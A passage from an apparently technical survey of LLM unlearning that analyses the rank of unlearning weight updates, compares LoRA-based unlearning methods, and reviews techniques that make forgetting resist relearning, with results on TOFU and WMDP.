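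The retain gradient can also cancel part of the forget gradient, as in the weak directions that Bai and colleagues analysed. The algebra alone doesn't determine whether this leaves a flatter or a sharper spectrum. If forget and retain text share their strongest activation directions, the cancellation may remove the directions that made the forget gradient look low-rank, which would flatten the spectrum. It could also remove weak directions instead, which would sharpen it.

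Rounding to bf16 distorts small weight changes most. For the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 52 per cent of the entries in the released weight change were exactly zero and that only 3 per cent of its directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Unlearning by full fine-tuning uses low learning rates and short runs, so rounding probably distorts the weight changes in released unlearned models too.

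### What researchers have measured in other fine-tuning

The best-known measurement, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, suggests that full fine-tuning does not produce low-rank updates. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code with full fine-tuning and decomposed the weight change at checkpoints between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. In the query matrix of layer 26, about half of the 4,096 directions were needed to capture 90% of the energy of the fine-tuned weights, and the weight change had a similar spectrum. At the earliest checkpoint, the ranks needed to capture 90% of the change were already 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. These ranks rose with more training data. They were higher in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and lower in the first and last layers of the model than in the middle ones.

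The paper describes this as a result about code and mathematics, but Biderman and colleagues say that they presented the spectral analysis only for continued pretraining, and that fine-tuning on instructions might give lower ranks. They add two caveats that matter for unlearning: full fine-tuning may fail to find low-rank solutions that exist, and rebuilding a delta accurately may take more directions than preserving its effect on a task. Unlearning also uses far fewer tokens. Ten passes over 10 per cent of TOFU come to roughly 240,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what the model had seen at Biderman and colleagues' first checkpoint. Since they found that rank rises with training, unlearning deltas might have lower ranks, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

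Two 2025 papers on reinforcement learning appear to disagree about the rank of its updates. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the parameters did not change, yet the update had nearly full rank. In their comparison, supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* instead calls such updates "low-rank yet effective" and examines a rank-1 version of a trained model. Both can be right, because the first counts the directions in the update and the second considers how much of the behaviour a few directions account for. The explanation offered for the low rank is that the model trains on its own output, so only a few important tokens drive the change. Unlearning usually trains on a fixed set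 of texts, so this explanation does not apply to it.

Altaf published the most useful later measurements in 2026, applying several measures to the same updates and including short training runs. Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 32-bit precision, without weight decay. One run used about 5 million tokens of instruction data, about one-fiftieth of the number Biderman and colleagues had used by their first checkpoint. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A control run used Wikipedia text with the word order scrambled. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices.

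| Matrix | Values above 1% of the largest | Effective rank | 90% rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuning delta | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 9.7 |
| DPO delta | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 5.3 |
| Scrambled-text delta | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 4.2 |
| Original weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 17.8 |
| Random noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 43.6 |

Even after only 5 million tokens of training, the 90% rank was about half the maximum. But the stable ranks were well below those of noise and below those of the original weights. The same contrast held in thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the stable rank of the update was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Biderman and colleagues' result therefore holds for the measure they used, but it does not mean that fine-tuning updates resemble noise.

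The averages conceal large differences between matrices. In the instruction-tuning delta, the stable rank was 3.2 per cent of the maximum in the query matrices and 25.1 per cent in the value matrices. Some of this gap comes from their shapes, because the query matrices can have a rank of up to 896 and the value matrices only 128. The absolute stable ranks were similar, at about 29 and 32. Compared with noise of the same shape, the query deltas were nearly eight times as concentrated and the value deltas about twice as concentrated. An unlearning method that changes only certain matrices could therefore give a very different average just because of which matrices it changes.

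Of these runs, the DPO run is the most similar to unlearning, because NPO adapts the DPO loss by treating the forget texts as rejected answers and using no preferred answers. Altaf's DPO run took about 570 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the usual range for unlearning by full fine-tuning. Its delta was about an eighth the size of the instruction-tuning delta and had roughly half the stable rank. This would be a sensible starting point for guessing the spectrum of an NPO delta, but it comes from one small model, and a model can learn preferences without losing any knowledge.

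Altaf's controls also show that a low stable rank in an unlearning delta would not prove that the change targets the forgotten knowledge. In a second DPO run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no overall preference to learn. That model chose the preferred answer in 51 per cent of held-out cases, against 65 per cent for the ordinary DPO model. Yet its delta had almost the same stable rank, 5.5 per cent of the maximum, and its strongest directions overlapped with the ordinary run's about as much as a repeat run's did with a new random seed. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated delta of all, which Altaf could not explain.

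### What is known about unlearning deltas

There appears to be no published comparison of effective rank, or any similar measure, across the weight updates from gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Altaf's paper does not include an unlearning run. Individual spectra may be in appendices or released code, but the claim that full fine-tuning produces low-rank unlearning updates is still a hypothesis with indirect support.

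The closest to a direct measurement comes from Sondej and colleagues, who unlearned biological hazards from Llama-3.1-8B and examined an MLP layer. With existing unlearning methods, 33 to 41 per cent of the weight change fell along the 50 strongest components of the layer's input activations on the forget set.

Sondej and colleagues calculated that percentage within a set of top components they had chosen to analyse, not within the whole delta, where the share may be much smaller. If the 50 activation directions did hold a third of the whole delta's energy, its 50 strongest singular directions would hold at least a third, because by the Eckart–Young theorem they hold at least as much energy as any other 50 input directions. That would be strong concentration in a matrix with thousands of directions. The figure also doesn't show how the rest of the change is distributed, and the 90% rank and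 the effective rank depend on that distribution.

Other support comes from experiments that impose low rank and still get good unlearning. Bai and colleagues discarded the weak singular directions of every gradient, which improved the balance between forgetting and usefulness on TOFU by an average of 0.0125. When they made an image classifier unlearn a tenth of its training data, the same step reduced the average gap to a fully retrained model from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points. These improvements are small, but if the weak directions were essential to forgetting, discarding them should have made the results worse.

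*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the limit more directly. Its method finds a low-rank subspace of the weights for a task and removes it, and the user chooses the rank. An experiment with two question-answering datasets compared ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and performance was much the same above rank 4. At lower ranks, the model forgot the target task less thoroughly and lost more of its ability on the similar task, probably because a very small subspace fits the target task poorly.

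These experiments show that a low-rank change can be enough for forgetting, at least on tests run right after unlearning. They provide little evidence about what change full fine-tuning would produce when the update is unrestricted.

The deltas would be easy to measure by subtracting the original weights from those of a released RMU model, which changes only a few layers, and reporting all four measures beside those of random matrices of the same shape. A fairer test would unlearn one model with each of the three losses, keep the weights in 32-bit precision, and add an ordinary fine-tuning run with the same optimizer and number of steps. Without that control, a low rank in an unlearning delta might only reflect a short run. When Altaf lengthened a run on Python code from about 680 steps to 1,820, to match the instruction-tuning run, the stable rank rose from 9.4 to 11.4 per cent of the maximum.

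### Why concentrated activation changes do not prove low rank

Some of the apparent support for low-rank updates comes from activations, but a change in activations along a few directions does not imply that the weight change is confined to a few directions. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning moves a model's activations mainly along their dominant components, and their simplified theory predicts that the squared movement along a component is proportional to its variance.

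A full-rank delta can produce the same pattern that seems to suggest a low-rank one. Suppose a weight matrix W is replaced with 0.99W. The delta is −0.01W, which has the same rank as W, usually the maximum. Every output of the layer shrinks by 1 per cent, so the outputs move furthest along the directions in which they were already largest. Apart from the effect of the average output, the squared movement along each component is proportional to the variance of the outputs along it, as the theory predicts.

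Low-rank structure in the output changes can also come entirely from the inputs. If nearly all the activations entering a layer point along one direction v, then ΔW·a is close to a multiple of ΔW·v for those tokens, and their outputs move along nearly the same line even if ΔW is random noise. The inequality that limited the singular values of the gradient also applies here, so each singular value of the output changes is at most the corresponding singular value of the activations multiplied by the largest singular value of ΔW.

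Activations in one layer also reflect changes to all the layers before it. RMU doesn't update the layers after its target, so their deltas are zero, but their activations change a great deal because their inputs have changed. A nonlinear step between two matrices can increase or decrease the number of directions a change spans.

The inference also fails in the opposite direction. If the activations barely vary along the input direction of a rank-1 delta, the delta hardly moves the dominant components unless its singular value is large or its output direction lies along one of them. The measured activation changes would then look small or scattered, and would not show that the weights had changed in only one direction.

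## How unlearning with low-rank adapters works

With full fine-tuning, the rank of the weight delta depends on the gradients and the optimizer. A LoRA adapter limits that rank to r before training starts. Unlearning with an adapter uses fewer computing resources, but in the most direct comparison so far, plain adapters reduced the model's general ability more than full fine-tuning did for a similar amount of forgetting. Researchers have since changed almost every part of the procedure to close this gap, and some of their changes remove the limit on rank.

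### One run, step by step

An unlearning run with adapters has five steps:

1. Freeze all the original weights.
2. Choose which weight matrices get an adapter, and choose the rank r.
3. Fill A with small random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as before.
4. Train A and B on the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss.
5. Merge the adapter by adding (α/r)BA to the original matrices, or keep it as a separate file.

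The best choice of matrices seems to depend on the material. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) made GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, forget passages it had memorised in pretraining. Adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, a common choice for teaching new tasks, did not reach the paper's forgetting threshold within 20 passes over the data. Adapters on the MLP layers succeeded more often. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget TOFU's invented authors, and adapters on the value matrices alone reduced verbatim extraction of the answers to zero. The two experiments also used different losses, but the contrast fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that knowledge from fine-tuning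 is easier to remove.

The starting values of A and B limit what the adapter can do early on. Write G for the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. The gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, which is zero at first because B is zero. The gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the delta is therefore

ΔW = −η(α/r)² · G AᵀA

where full fine-tuning would have produced −ηG. The factor AᵀA lets through only the part of the gradient that lies along A's r random input directions. With r = 16 and 4,096 inputs, that is on average 0.4 per cent of the gradient's energy, if the rows of A are perpendicular and equally long. A begins to move from the second step onwards, so the adapter can turn towards more useful directions, but this takes time.

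For the forget loss, a common choice is gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Cha and colleagues replaced the gradient ascent part with an inverted hinge loss:

L_IHL = 1 + p(x) − p(v)

where x is the token to forget and v is the most probable alternative. Gradient ascent pushes on the score of x in proportion to 1 − p(x), which grows as the model forgets the token. Under the inverted hinge loss the push is p(x)·(1 − p(x) + p(v)), which fades as p(x) approaches zero. When p(x) has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes with a strength of 0.99, and the inverted hinge loss with at most 0.02.

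### Separate and merged adapters

A separate adapter is a small file stored alongside the unchanged original weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and may want to reverse a deletion later. A separate adapter offers no protection in an open release, because everyone who downloads it also has the original weights.

A merged model runs as fast as the original, and its file stores only the sum W₀ + BA. Nobody can recover the adapter directly from this sum, because subtracting any matrix of rank r leaves another candidate for W₀. Someone without the original weights would need some other trace of the training, such as intruder dimensions. These are strong singular directions that fine-tuning can add and that resemble none of the original ones.

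### Plain adapters against full fine-tuning

Cha and colleagues ran the main comparison on forget sets of 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, from a collection of training texts that are easy to extract from language models. They stopped each run once two measures of memorisation had fallen below the model's values on text it had never seen, so they could compare the damage from each method at a similar level of forgetting. The table gives averages over five forget sets for GPT-Neo 1.3B with rank-16 adapters. Extraction likelihood measures how much the model's output overlaps with the original passage, and perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so lower is better for both.

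| Method | Passes over the data | Extraction likelihood (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.6 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, gradient difference | 12.8 | 2.2 | 48.4 | 10.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, inverted hinge | 7.6 | 0.7 | 48.4 | 11.0 |
| Plain LoRA, gradient difference | 19.3 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.8 |
| Plain LoRA, inverted hinge | 20.0 | 1.7 | 47.1 | 14.9 |
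| LoRA with Fisher start, gradient difference | 7.8 | 1.9 | 44.2 | 54.5 |
| LoRA with Fisher start, inverted hinge | 13.0 | 0.5 | 48.3 | 14.7 |

With gradient difference, the plain LoRA adapter left perplexity about three times as high as full fine-tuning did. With the inverted hinge loss, it did less damage, but forgetting was slow. After the maximum of 20 passes, the model still predicted 44.6 per cent of the forget-set tokens correctly, compared with 30.4 per cent for full fine-tuning. More passes or a higher learning rate increased forgetting with plain LoRA but did more damage to the model's other abilities.

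Cha and colleagues blame the low rank, which they think restricts the update too strongly. Their experiment cannot quite establish this because they used a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, far above the range that Abitante and colleagues give for full fine-tuning. Tuning each method separately might widen or narrow the gap.

### Starting from weights that matter to the forget set

The "Fisher start" in the table is Cha and colleagues' remedy for the random initialisation. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the prediction error over the forget set and, separately, over the retain set. Each average estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on that set are to the weight. They then divide the forget-set average by the retain-set average. A weight with a high ratio seems to matter mainly for the material to be forgotten.

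The adapter starts as the best rank-r approximation of the original matrix, where errors in high-ratio weights count more. This weighted problem has no closed-form solution in general, so Cha and colleagues give all the weights in a row the same importance, which lets a single singular value decomposition solve it. For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and let r = 1. An ordinary approximation keeps the second row because it is larger. If errors in the first row count double, that row is scaled to (4, 0), which is larger than (0, 3), so the approximation keeps the first row instead. The adapter then starts with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the frozen matrix keeps the rest.

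Because the adapter starts at a nonzero value, B\*A\*, the method subtracts that value from the frozen weights W to leave the model's behaviour unchanged at the start of training. Removing the trained adapter BA therefore leaves W − B\*A\*, not the original W. The total change to the weights, BA − B\*A\*, can have a rank of up to 2r, where r is the adapter's rank.

In the table, the Fisher start reduced the number of passes needed with both losses. With gradient difference it made the damage worse, so the plain adapter's slow training cannot have been the only cause of its high perplexity. With the inverted hinge loss, as Cha and colleagues recommend, reasoning accuracy came close to that of full fine-tuning, but perplexity was still 14.7, compared with 11.0 for full fine-tuning (16.0 and 10.7 for the 2.7B model). Later work cites this paper as evidence that adapters match or beat full fine-tuning,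 but on perplexity they do so only when full fine-tuning uses a weaker loss.

The benefit of the Fisher start also varies with the benchmark. In their work on representation-guided unlearning, Xiao and colleagues compared several adapter methods, counting only models that kept at least 95 per cent of their general usefulness. The Fisher start did better than a random start on TOFU but worse on WMDP. Plain LoRA with gradient difference cut average accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6 to 47.7 per cent, while the Fisher start cut it only to 50.2. They suspect the importance scores are the cause, because a single weight usually helps represent many concepts, so one that matters for the forget set often matters for the retain set too.

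### Starting from activations

Xiao and colleagues' own method, ReGLU, ignores the importance of individual weights and looks at a layer's outputs. Ideally, a delta would change these outputs a lot on forget text and very little on retain text, which they express as maximising

(1 − β) · E_f ‖ΔW·a‖² − β · E_r ‖ΔW·a‖²

where a is the incoming activation, E_f and E_r are averages over the forget and retain sets, and β sets the balance. They estimate how the layer's outputs vary on each set, subtract β times the retain matrix from (1 − β) times the forget matrix, and take the r leading eigenvectors of the result as the columns of Q. The adapter starts as B = Q and A = QᵀW₀, so that BA = QQᵀW₀, the part of the original layer whose output lies along those r directions.

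They claim in a theorem that this initialisation maximises the objective, but they prove it only for updates that project the layer's output onto r directions. Without that restriction the objective has no maximum, because doubling any update with a positive score quadruples the score. The method therefore sets the direction of the update, and training determines its size.

The second component is a penalty added during training, ‖BᵀP‖²_F, where the columns of P are the main directions of the retain-set outputs. It discourages the adapter from writing to those directions. On WMDP with gradient difference, the new initialization alone lowered average accuracy from plain LoRA's 47.7 per cent to 39.9, the penalty alone to 40.4, and the two together to 35.1. With the inverted hinge loss, the full method lowered it from 47.2 to 41.4. Chance is 25 per cent, so the model kept a good deal of its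 ability to answer in every case.

The penalty also falls far short of strictly separating the adapter from the retain directions. Xiao and colleagues score how perpendicular the columns of B are to those directions, with 1 meaning fully perpendicular. ReGLU scored 0.87 and the Fisher start 0.70. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would score above 0.999, so both adapters overlapped with the retain directions far more than a random direction would.

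The new initialization takes much less compute because it needs no gradients. For Llama-2-7B and the 10 per cent forget set of TOFU, Xiao and colleagues needed 23.3 GPU hours to compute the Fisher initialization and 0.12 to compute their own, which used a fast approximation to find the eigenvectors.

### Blocking the retain directions at the input

Ju and colleagues constrain the input of the adapter instead of its output. They run the original model on the retain set, record one activation vector per example at each adapted matrix, and find the directions that hold 90 per cent of the energy. With those directions as the columns of U, the delta is

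ΔW = (α/r) · BA(I − UUᵀ)

The last factor removes the protected directions before the activation reaches the adapter. If (1, 0, 0) is protected, an activation of (10, 0, 1) reaches the adapter as (0, 0, 1). The delta still has rank at most r, and detaching the adapter still restores the original model.

They trained the model to give a fixed refusal to each forget question, while raising its loss on the original answer and keeping an ordinary retain loss. On TOFU, with 5 per cent of the authors to forget, they compared the method with an otherwise identical version that used plain LoRA. The projection raised overlap with the correct answers on the retain set from 0.90 to 0.96 and TOFU's overall utility score from 0.61 to 0.69. Both versions reduced verbatim extraction to zero.

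The null-space projection protects less than its name suggests, and the retain loss provides most of the protection. When Ju and colleagues kept the projection but dropped the retain loss, the overlap on the retain set fell to 0.30 and the utility score fell to zero. One likely reason the projection protects so little is that the method covers at most 128 directions in each matrix and records only one token position per example, so activations at other positions may lie well outside the protected space.

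On WMDP, the full method reduced biology accuracy from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 57.7 to 56.5. This is a better balance between forgetting and retention than ReGLU's, but the final models were selected differently in the two sets of experiments. Ju and colleagues also did not run the plain LoRA version on WMDP, so we don't know how much the projection contributed there. Their baselines look weak too, since even RMU ended at 23 per cent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

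### Bounding the entries of the delta

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, put the damage down to the size of the weights. They proved for a simple network that as gradient ascent drives the loss towards infinity, the output scores also grow without limit, and so must either the last layer's weights or its gradients. In 1,000 steps on Phi-1.5, with rank-4 adapters and gradient difference, the norm of the MLP components grew about 280-fold. The attention layers were much more stable. Their remedy is to pass the adapter of each MLP matrix through a sine function:

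ΔW = sin(ω·BA)

The sine acts on each entry separately, so no entry can exceed 1 in absolute value. This limit is loose because a typical pretrained weight is around 0.02.

The sine also removes the limit on rank. When ω·BA is small, its sine is nearly the same matrix, so the delta stays close to rank r. When ω is large, the sine oscillates across the range of entries, and the delta can have full rank even though the adapter has no more parameters than an ordinary one of rank 4. Forgetting scores improved as Garg and colleagues raised ω, levelling off at about 100. The higher rank might explain this, but so might a larger delta, since for small entries the sine roughly multiplies BA by ω. The hyperbolic tangent is also bounded by −1 and 1 but did considerably worse, so boundedness alone does not explain the result.

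Forget quality on TOFU is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between them. When Phi-1.5 had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, plain rank-4 LoRA reportedly scored about 10⁻¹⁵ and the sine version 0.94, with utility unchanged from the original model.

The size of this gain is doubtful, since five repeated runs averaged only 0.72. A more serious problem is that the test compares truth ratios, which measure the probabilities of wrong answers relative to those of correct ones. On the forget set, the sine model and the original model both have a truth ratio of 0.48, while the retrained model's is 0.63. It is hard to see how the sine model could pass a test of whether it resembles the retrained model.

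The paper's comparison with full fine-tuning on TOFU is also doubtful. Its "full fine-tuning" scores change with the LoRA rank, which should be impossible. Garg and colleagues credit these baselines to Cha and colleagues, who used adapters for all their TOFU runs, so the rows are probably mislabelled. The comparison on GPT-Neo 1.3B is sounder, because Cha and colleagues did run full fine-tuning there. Full fine-tuning gave an extraction likelihood of 2.2 per cent and a perplexity of 10.8. For the sine adapter, Garg and colleagues report an extraction likelihood of 0.3 per cent, with a perplexity of 10.9 in one table and 12.1 in another.

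### Rebuilding the full gradient

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recover-to-Forget*, use an adapter only to collect gradients. They rephrase the target question in five ways, compute the gradients for a rank-8 adapter on each version and average them. A separate decoder network uses this average to estimate the full gradient, and they use the estimate to take one step on the full weights. The resulting model has no adapter to detach, and its delta can have a rank well above 8.

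Liu and colleagues train the decoder on a smaller model, where they can compute both the LoRA gradient and the full gradient. At the usual LoRA initialization, the decoder must estimate the nearly 16.8 million entries of a 4096 × 4096 matrix's full gradient from the 32,768 entries of the gradient for B. Their bound on the error has three parts: the decoder's error on the smaller model, the difference between the two distributions of gradients, and the difference between the two models' full gradients on the same input. Training the decoder reduces only the first part.

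They tested the method on a model with about 7 billion parameters. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, plain LoRA suppressed the target answer in 68.2 per cent of cases with one phrasing and 74.9 per cent with several, compared with 84.7 per cent for the true full gradient and 89.3 per cent for the reconstructed one. Retained general performance was, in the same order, 95.3, 94.8, 91.1 and 95.7 per cent. The methods ranked the same by success rate on WMDP, at 65.7, 71.5, 82.3 and 86.5 per cent.

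The reconstruction did better than the full gradient, which accuracy cannot explain, because an accurate reconstruction should do only about as well as the full gradient. The rephrasing might explain it, since rephrasing added 6.7 points to plain LoRA on RWKU and the full-gradient baseline used only the target example. A full gradient averaged over the same five phrasings might have matched the reconstruction.

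### What rank does to ordinary scores

Researchers who varied the rank have mostly found either little effect or a modest benefit from higher ranks. When Ju and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 128, retention and utility hardly changed, verbatim extraction stayed at zero, and the answers came slightly closer to the intended refusals. For ReGLU, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality on TOFU improved from −3.3 at rank 8 to −2.8 at rank 16 and −1.4 at rank 32. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions showed no clear trend, at 30.5, 27.9 and 28.4 per cent for the same ranks. Xiao and colleagues warn that a very high rank may damage retained knowledge more if the penalty on the retain directions is too weak, but they did not test ranks above 32.

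Raising the rank helped most where low-rank adapters had barely worked. In the results that Garg and colleagues reproduce for the inverted hinge loss with Fisher initialization, forget quality on Phi-1.5 rose from about 10⁻¹² at rank 4 to 0.02 at rank 32, while utility stayed at 0.51. However, a higher rank did not make up for a poor loss function. Cha and colleagues found that plain LoRA with gradient difference failed on some forget sets even at high ranks.

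Garg and colleagues' sweep over adapter ranks is weak evidence of how the rank of a weight update affects unlearning, because the sine function lets even a rank-4 adapter produce a high-rank update. Their forget quality was 0.94 at rank 4 and between 0.59 and 0.66 at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

The sweeps also make it hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the delta's size. If α stays fixed, raising r shrinks the factor α/r but adds more terms to BA. Changing the rank alone can therefore make the delta larger or smaller, and may also change the best learning rate.

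Ju and colleagues adapted four attention matrices in each of 16 layers. At rank 8, the low end of their sweep, the whole change occupied at most 512 directions across 64 matrices. This was enough to stop verbatim extraction on TOFU, so it sets an upper limit on the rank needed there. By contrast, full fine-tuning on other tasks tends to produce deltas whose 90% rank is in the thousands.

### What the scores leave open

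These scores show that the model no longer answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. In one control run, Ju and colleagues trained the model to give the refusals but dropped the penalty on the original answers. Its answers were closer to the intended refusals than those of any other version they tried, with a similarity score of 0.87. Yet its extraction strength, the share of the original answer that the model can complete word for word, was 0.83, compared with 0.96 before unlearning.

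With the penalty, extraction strength fell to zero, but this too tests only what the model outputs. Ju and colleagues also tested outputs, using harder questions. They translated the WMDP questions into three languages and wrapped them in jailbreak prompts, and accuracy never rose above 26.6 per cent in biology or 29.5 per cent in cybersecurity. Unlike relearning and quantization, these checks don't change the model's weights.

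A separate adapter is the extreme case, because it can score perfectly on all of these benchmarks while the frozen matrices still hold everything the model had learned. Merging the adapter into those matrices leaves the outputs the same apart from rounding, so the scores are the same too.

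## Which directions unlearning changes

A rank limit caps the number of directions an adapter can change in a matrix, but does not determine which ones. Gradients tend to be larger along input directions where the activations are strong, so ordinary unlearning tends to change the weights most along those directions. Later training on related text follows similar gradients, which may be why it undoes the forgetting so easily. Two research groups have built unlearning methods on this idea.

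### What relearning reverses

To study relearning attacks, Xiao and colleagues tracked the activations of Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and relearning. At each of the 32 layers, they recorded the MLP block's output for every token in the WMDP cybersecurity forget set. They then computed the principal components of these outputs, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them, from the dominant components to a long tail of minor ones.

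Write h_o for an activation in the original model, h_u for the same activation after unlearning and h_r after relearning. For a component v_k, the two measures are

Change ratio = |(h_u − h_o)·v_k| / Σ_j |(h_u − h_o)·v_j|

Recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

Suppose unlearning lowers an activation's value along a dominant component from 10 to 4, and relearning brings it back to 9.5. The recovery ratio is 5.5/6, or 92 per cent. Along a minor component, the value might fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and return to 0.21, a recovery of 10 per cent. If the activation had only these two components, the dominant one would account for 98 per cent of the change from unlearning.

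The measurements on Llama followed this pattern. Gradient ascent mostly changed the leading components, whose recovery ratios were often above 90 per cent, much higher than those of the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO and RMU, when they used only a quarter of the forget set, and when they trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights.

The recovery ratios for minor components are less reliable because unlearning hardly changes those components, so the denominator is close to zero. If unlearning moves a value by 0.01 and relearning happens to move it by 0.05, the ratio is 5 or −5, neither of which means much.

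### The theory and its assumptions

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximation for the recovery ratio after T steps of relearning:

Recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the original activations along component k (so σ_k is a standard deviation, not a singular value of the weight delta), and c is a positive constant. With c = 0.0003 and T = 100 steps, a component with σ = 10 has an exponent of −3 and recovers by 95 per cent. A component with σ = 1 has an exponent of −0.03 and recovers by 3 per cent. It would need 10,000 steps to reach 95 per cent.

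By this formula, every component recovers if relearning continues for long enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a second argument. Let ρ be the share of a component's variance that examples on the same topic have in common. In a batch of B examples, the relearning gradient along that component has a signal-to-noise ratio of about √(Bρ/(1−ρ)). With 32 examples, the ratio is 17 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.57 if ρ is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues assume ρ is near 1 for dominant components, which represent things like topic and syntax, and near 0 for minor components, which they think represent details of individual examples. If so, relearning one set of facts gives little information about the minor components of another set.

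The formula assumes that activations are a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only for small changes, yet the relearning runs on WMDP lasted 100 passes over the data. It also assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same vector. If this were true, unlearning could not be selective, because a step on a passage about computer security would move the activations on a cake recipe just as far. Xiao and colleagues call this a first-order approximation and expect their conclusions to hold under moderate departures from it.

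The theory also assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget text, which is plausible when both are about the same subject. For RMU, it assumes that the random target vector is small compared with the activations. If the target is large, the activations move mainly towards it, regardless of how much they originally varied in that direction.

### Minor Component Unlearning

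If relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant components, an obvious remedy is to leave those components out of the forget loss. Xiao and colleagues call their version Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). It has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the forget set and record the activations.
2. Compute their mean and their K − 1 strongest principal components.
3. During training, remove from each activation the parts that lie along the mean and those components.
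4. Compute the forget loss on what remains.

Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the first coordinate is the dominant component. The loss is computed only from (0, 1), so its gradient acts directly only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate can still change, because training changes weights that also affect it. Xiao and colleagues set the number of dominant components, K, to 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so the "minor" part includes more than 99 per cent of all directions.

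They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that turns the output of each MLP block away from its original direction. For one token, the MLP Breaking loss is

max( 0, (h · h_o) / ‖h_o‖² )

where h is the current output and h_o the original one. The loss starts at 1 and reaches zero when the two are perpendicular.

### Filtering the gradient

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, acts on the gradient instead of the loss. It removes the dominant components from each token's incoming activation a and output gradient g before multiplying them to form the weight gradient. MCU directly restricts only g in the matrix that produces the activation, so it does not restrict the input directions of the weight change.

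Xiao and colleagues explain CIR's effect in terms of curvature, which measures how steeply the relearning loss rises when the weights move away from its minimum. In a simplified model, the part of the unlearning change that links input direction i to output direction j shrinks during relearning in proportion to

exp(−η · α_i · β_j · T)

where η is the learning rate, α_i is the strength of the activations along direction i, and β_j is the strength of the output gradients along direction j. CIR keeps only changes for which both α_i and β_j are small, so relearning should reverse them slowly. This holds only if the directions that CIR removes are also the strongest ones during relearning.

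The table gives Xiao and colleagues' results for cybersecurity. They used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the model on the facts behind 80 per cent of the questions and testing it on the rest. The scores are the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. One row uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each unlearning gradient after moving the weights slightly towards relearning, so that the forgetting depends less on the exact weights.

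| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
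| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

Relearning almost fully reversed RMU, raising its score from 28.7 to 54.6, while MLP Breaking with both CIR and MCU reached only 31.6. Most of this added resistance to relearning came from CIR. With MLP Breaking, CIR alone lowered the score after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered the score after relearning by 0.7 points, and general knowledge fell by 3.5.

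The combination with SAM did better still, at 28.5, though Xiao and colleagues report this result only in their full table, not the main one. SAM did worse than MCU on biology and on the dates of historical events. After relearning, MLP Breaking with CIR scored 31.4 with SAM and 26.4 with MCU on biology, and 36.9 and 30.9 on the dates.

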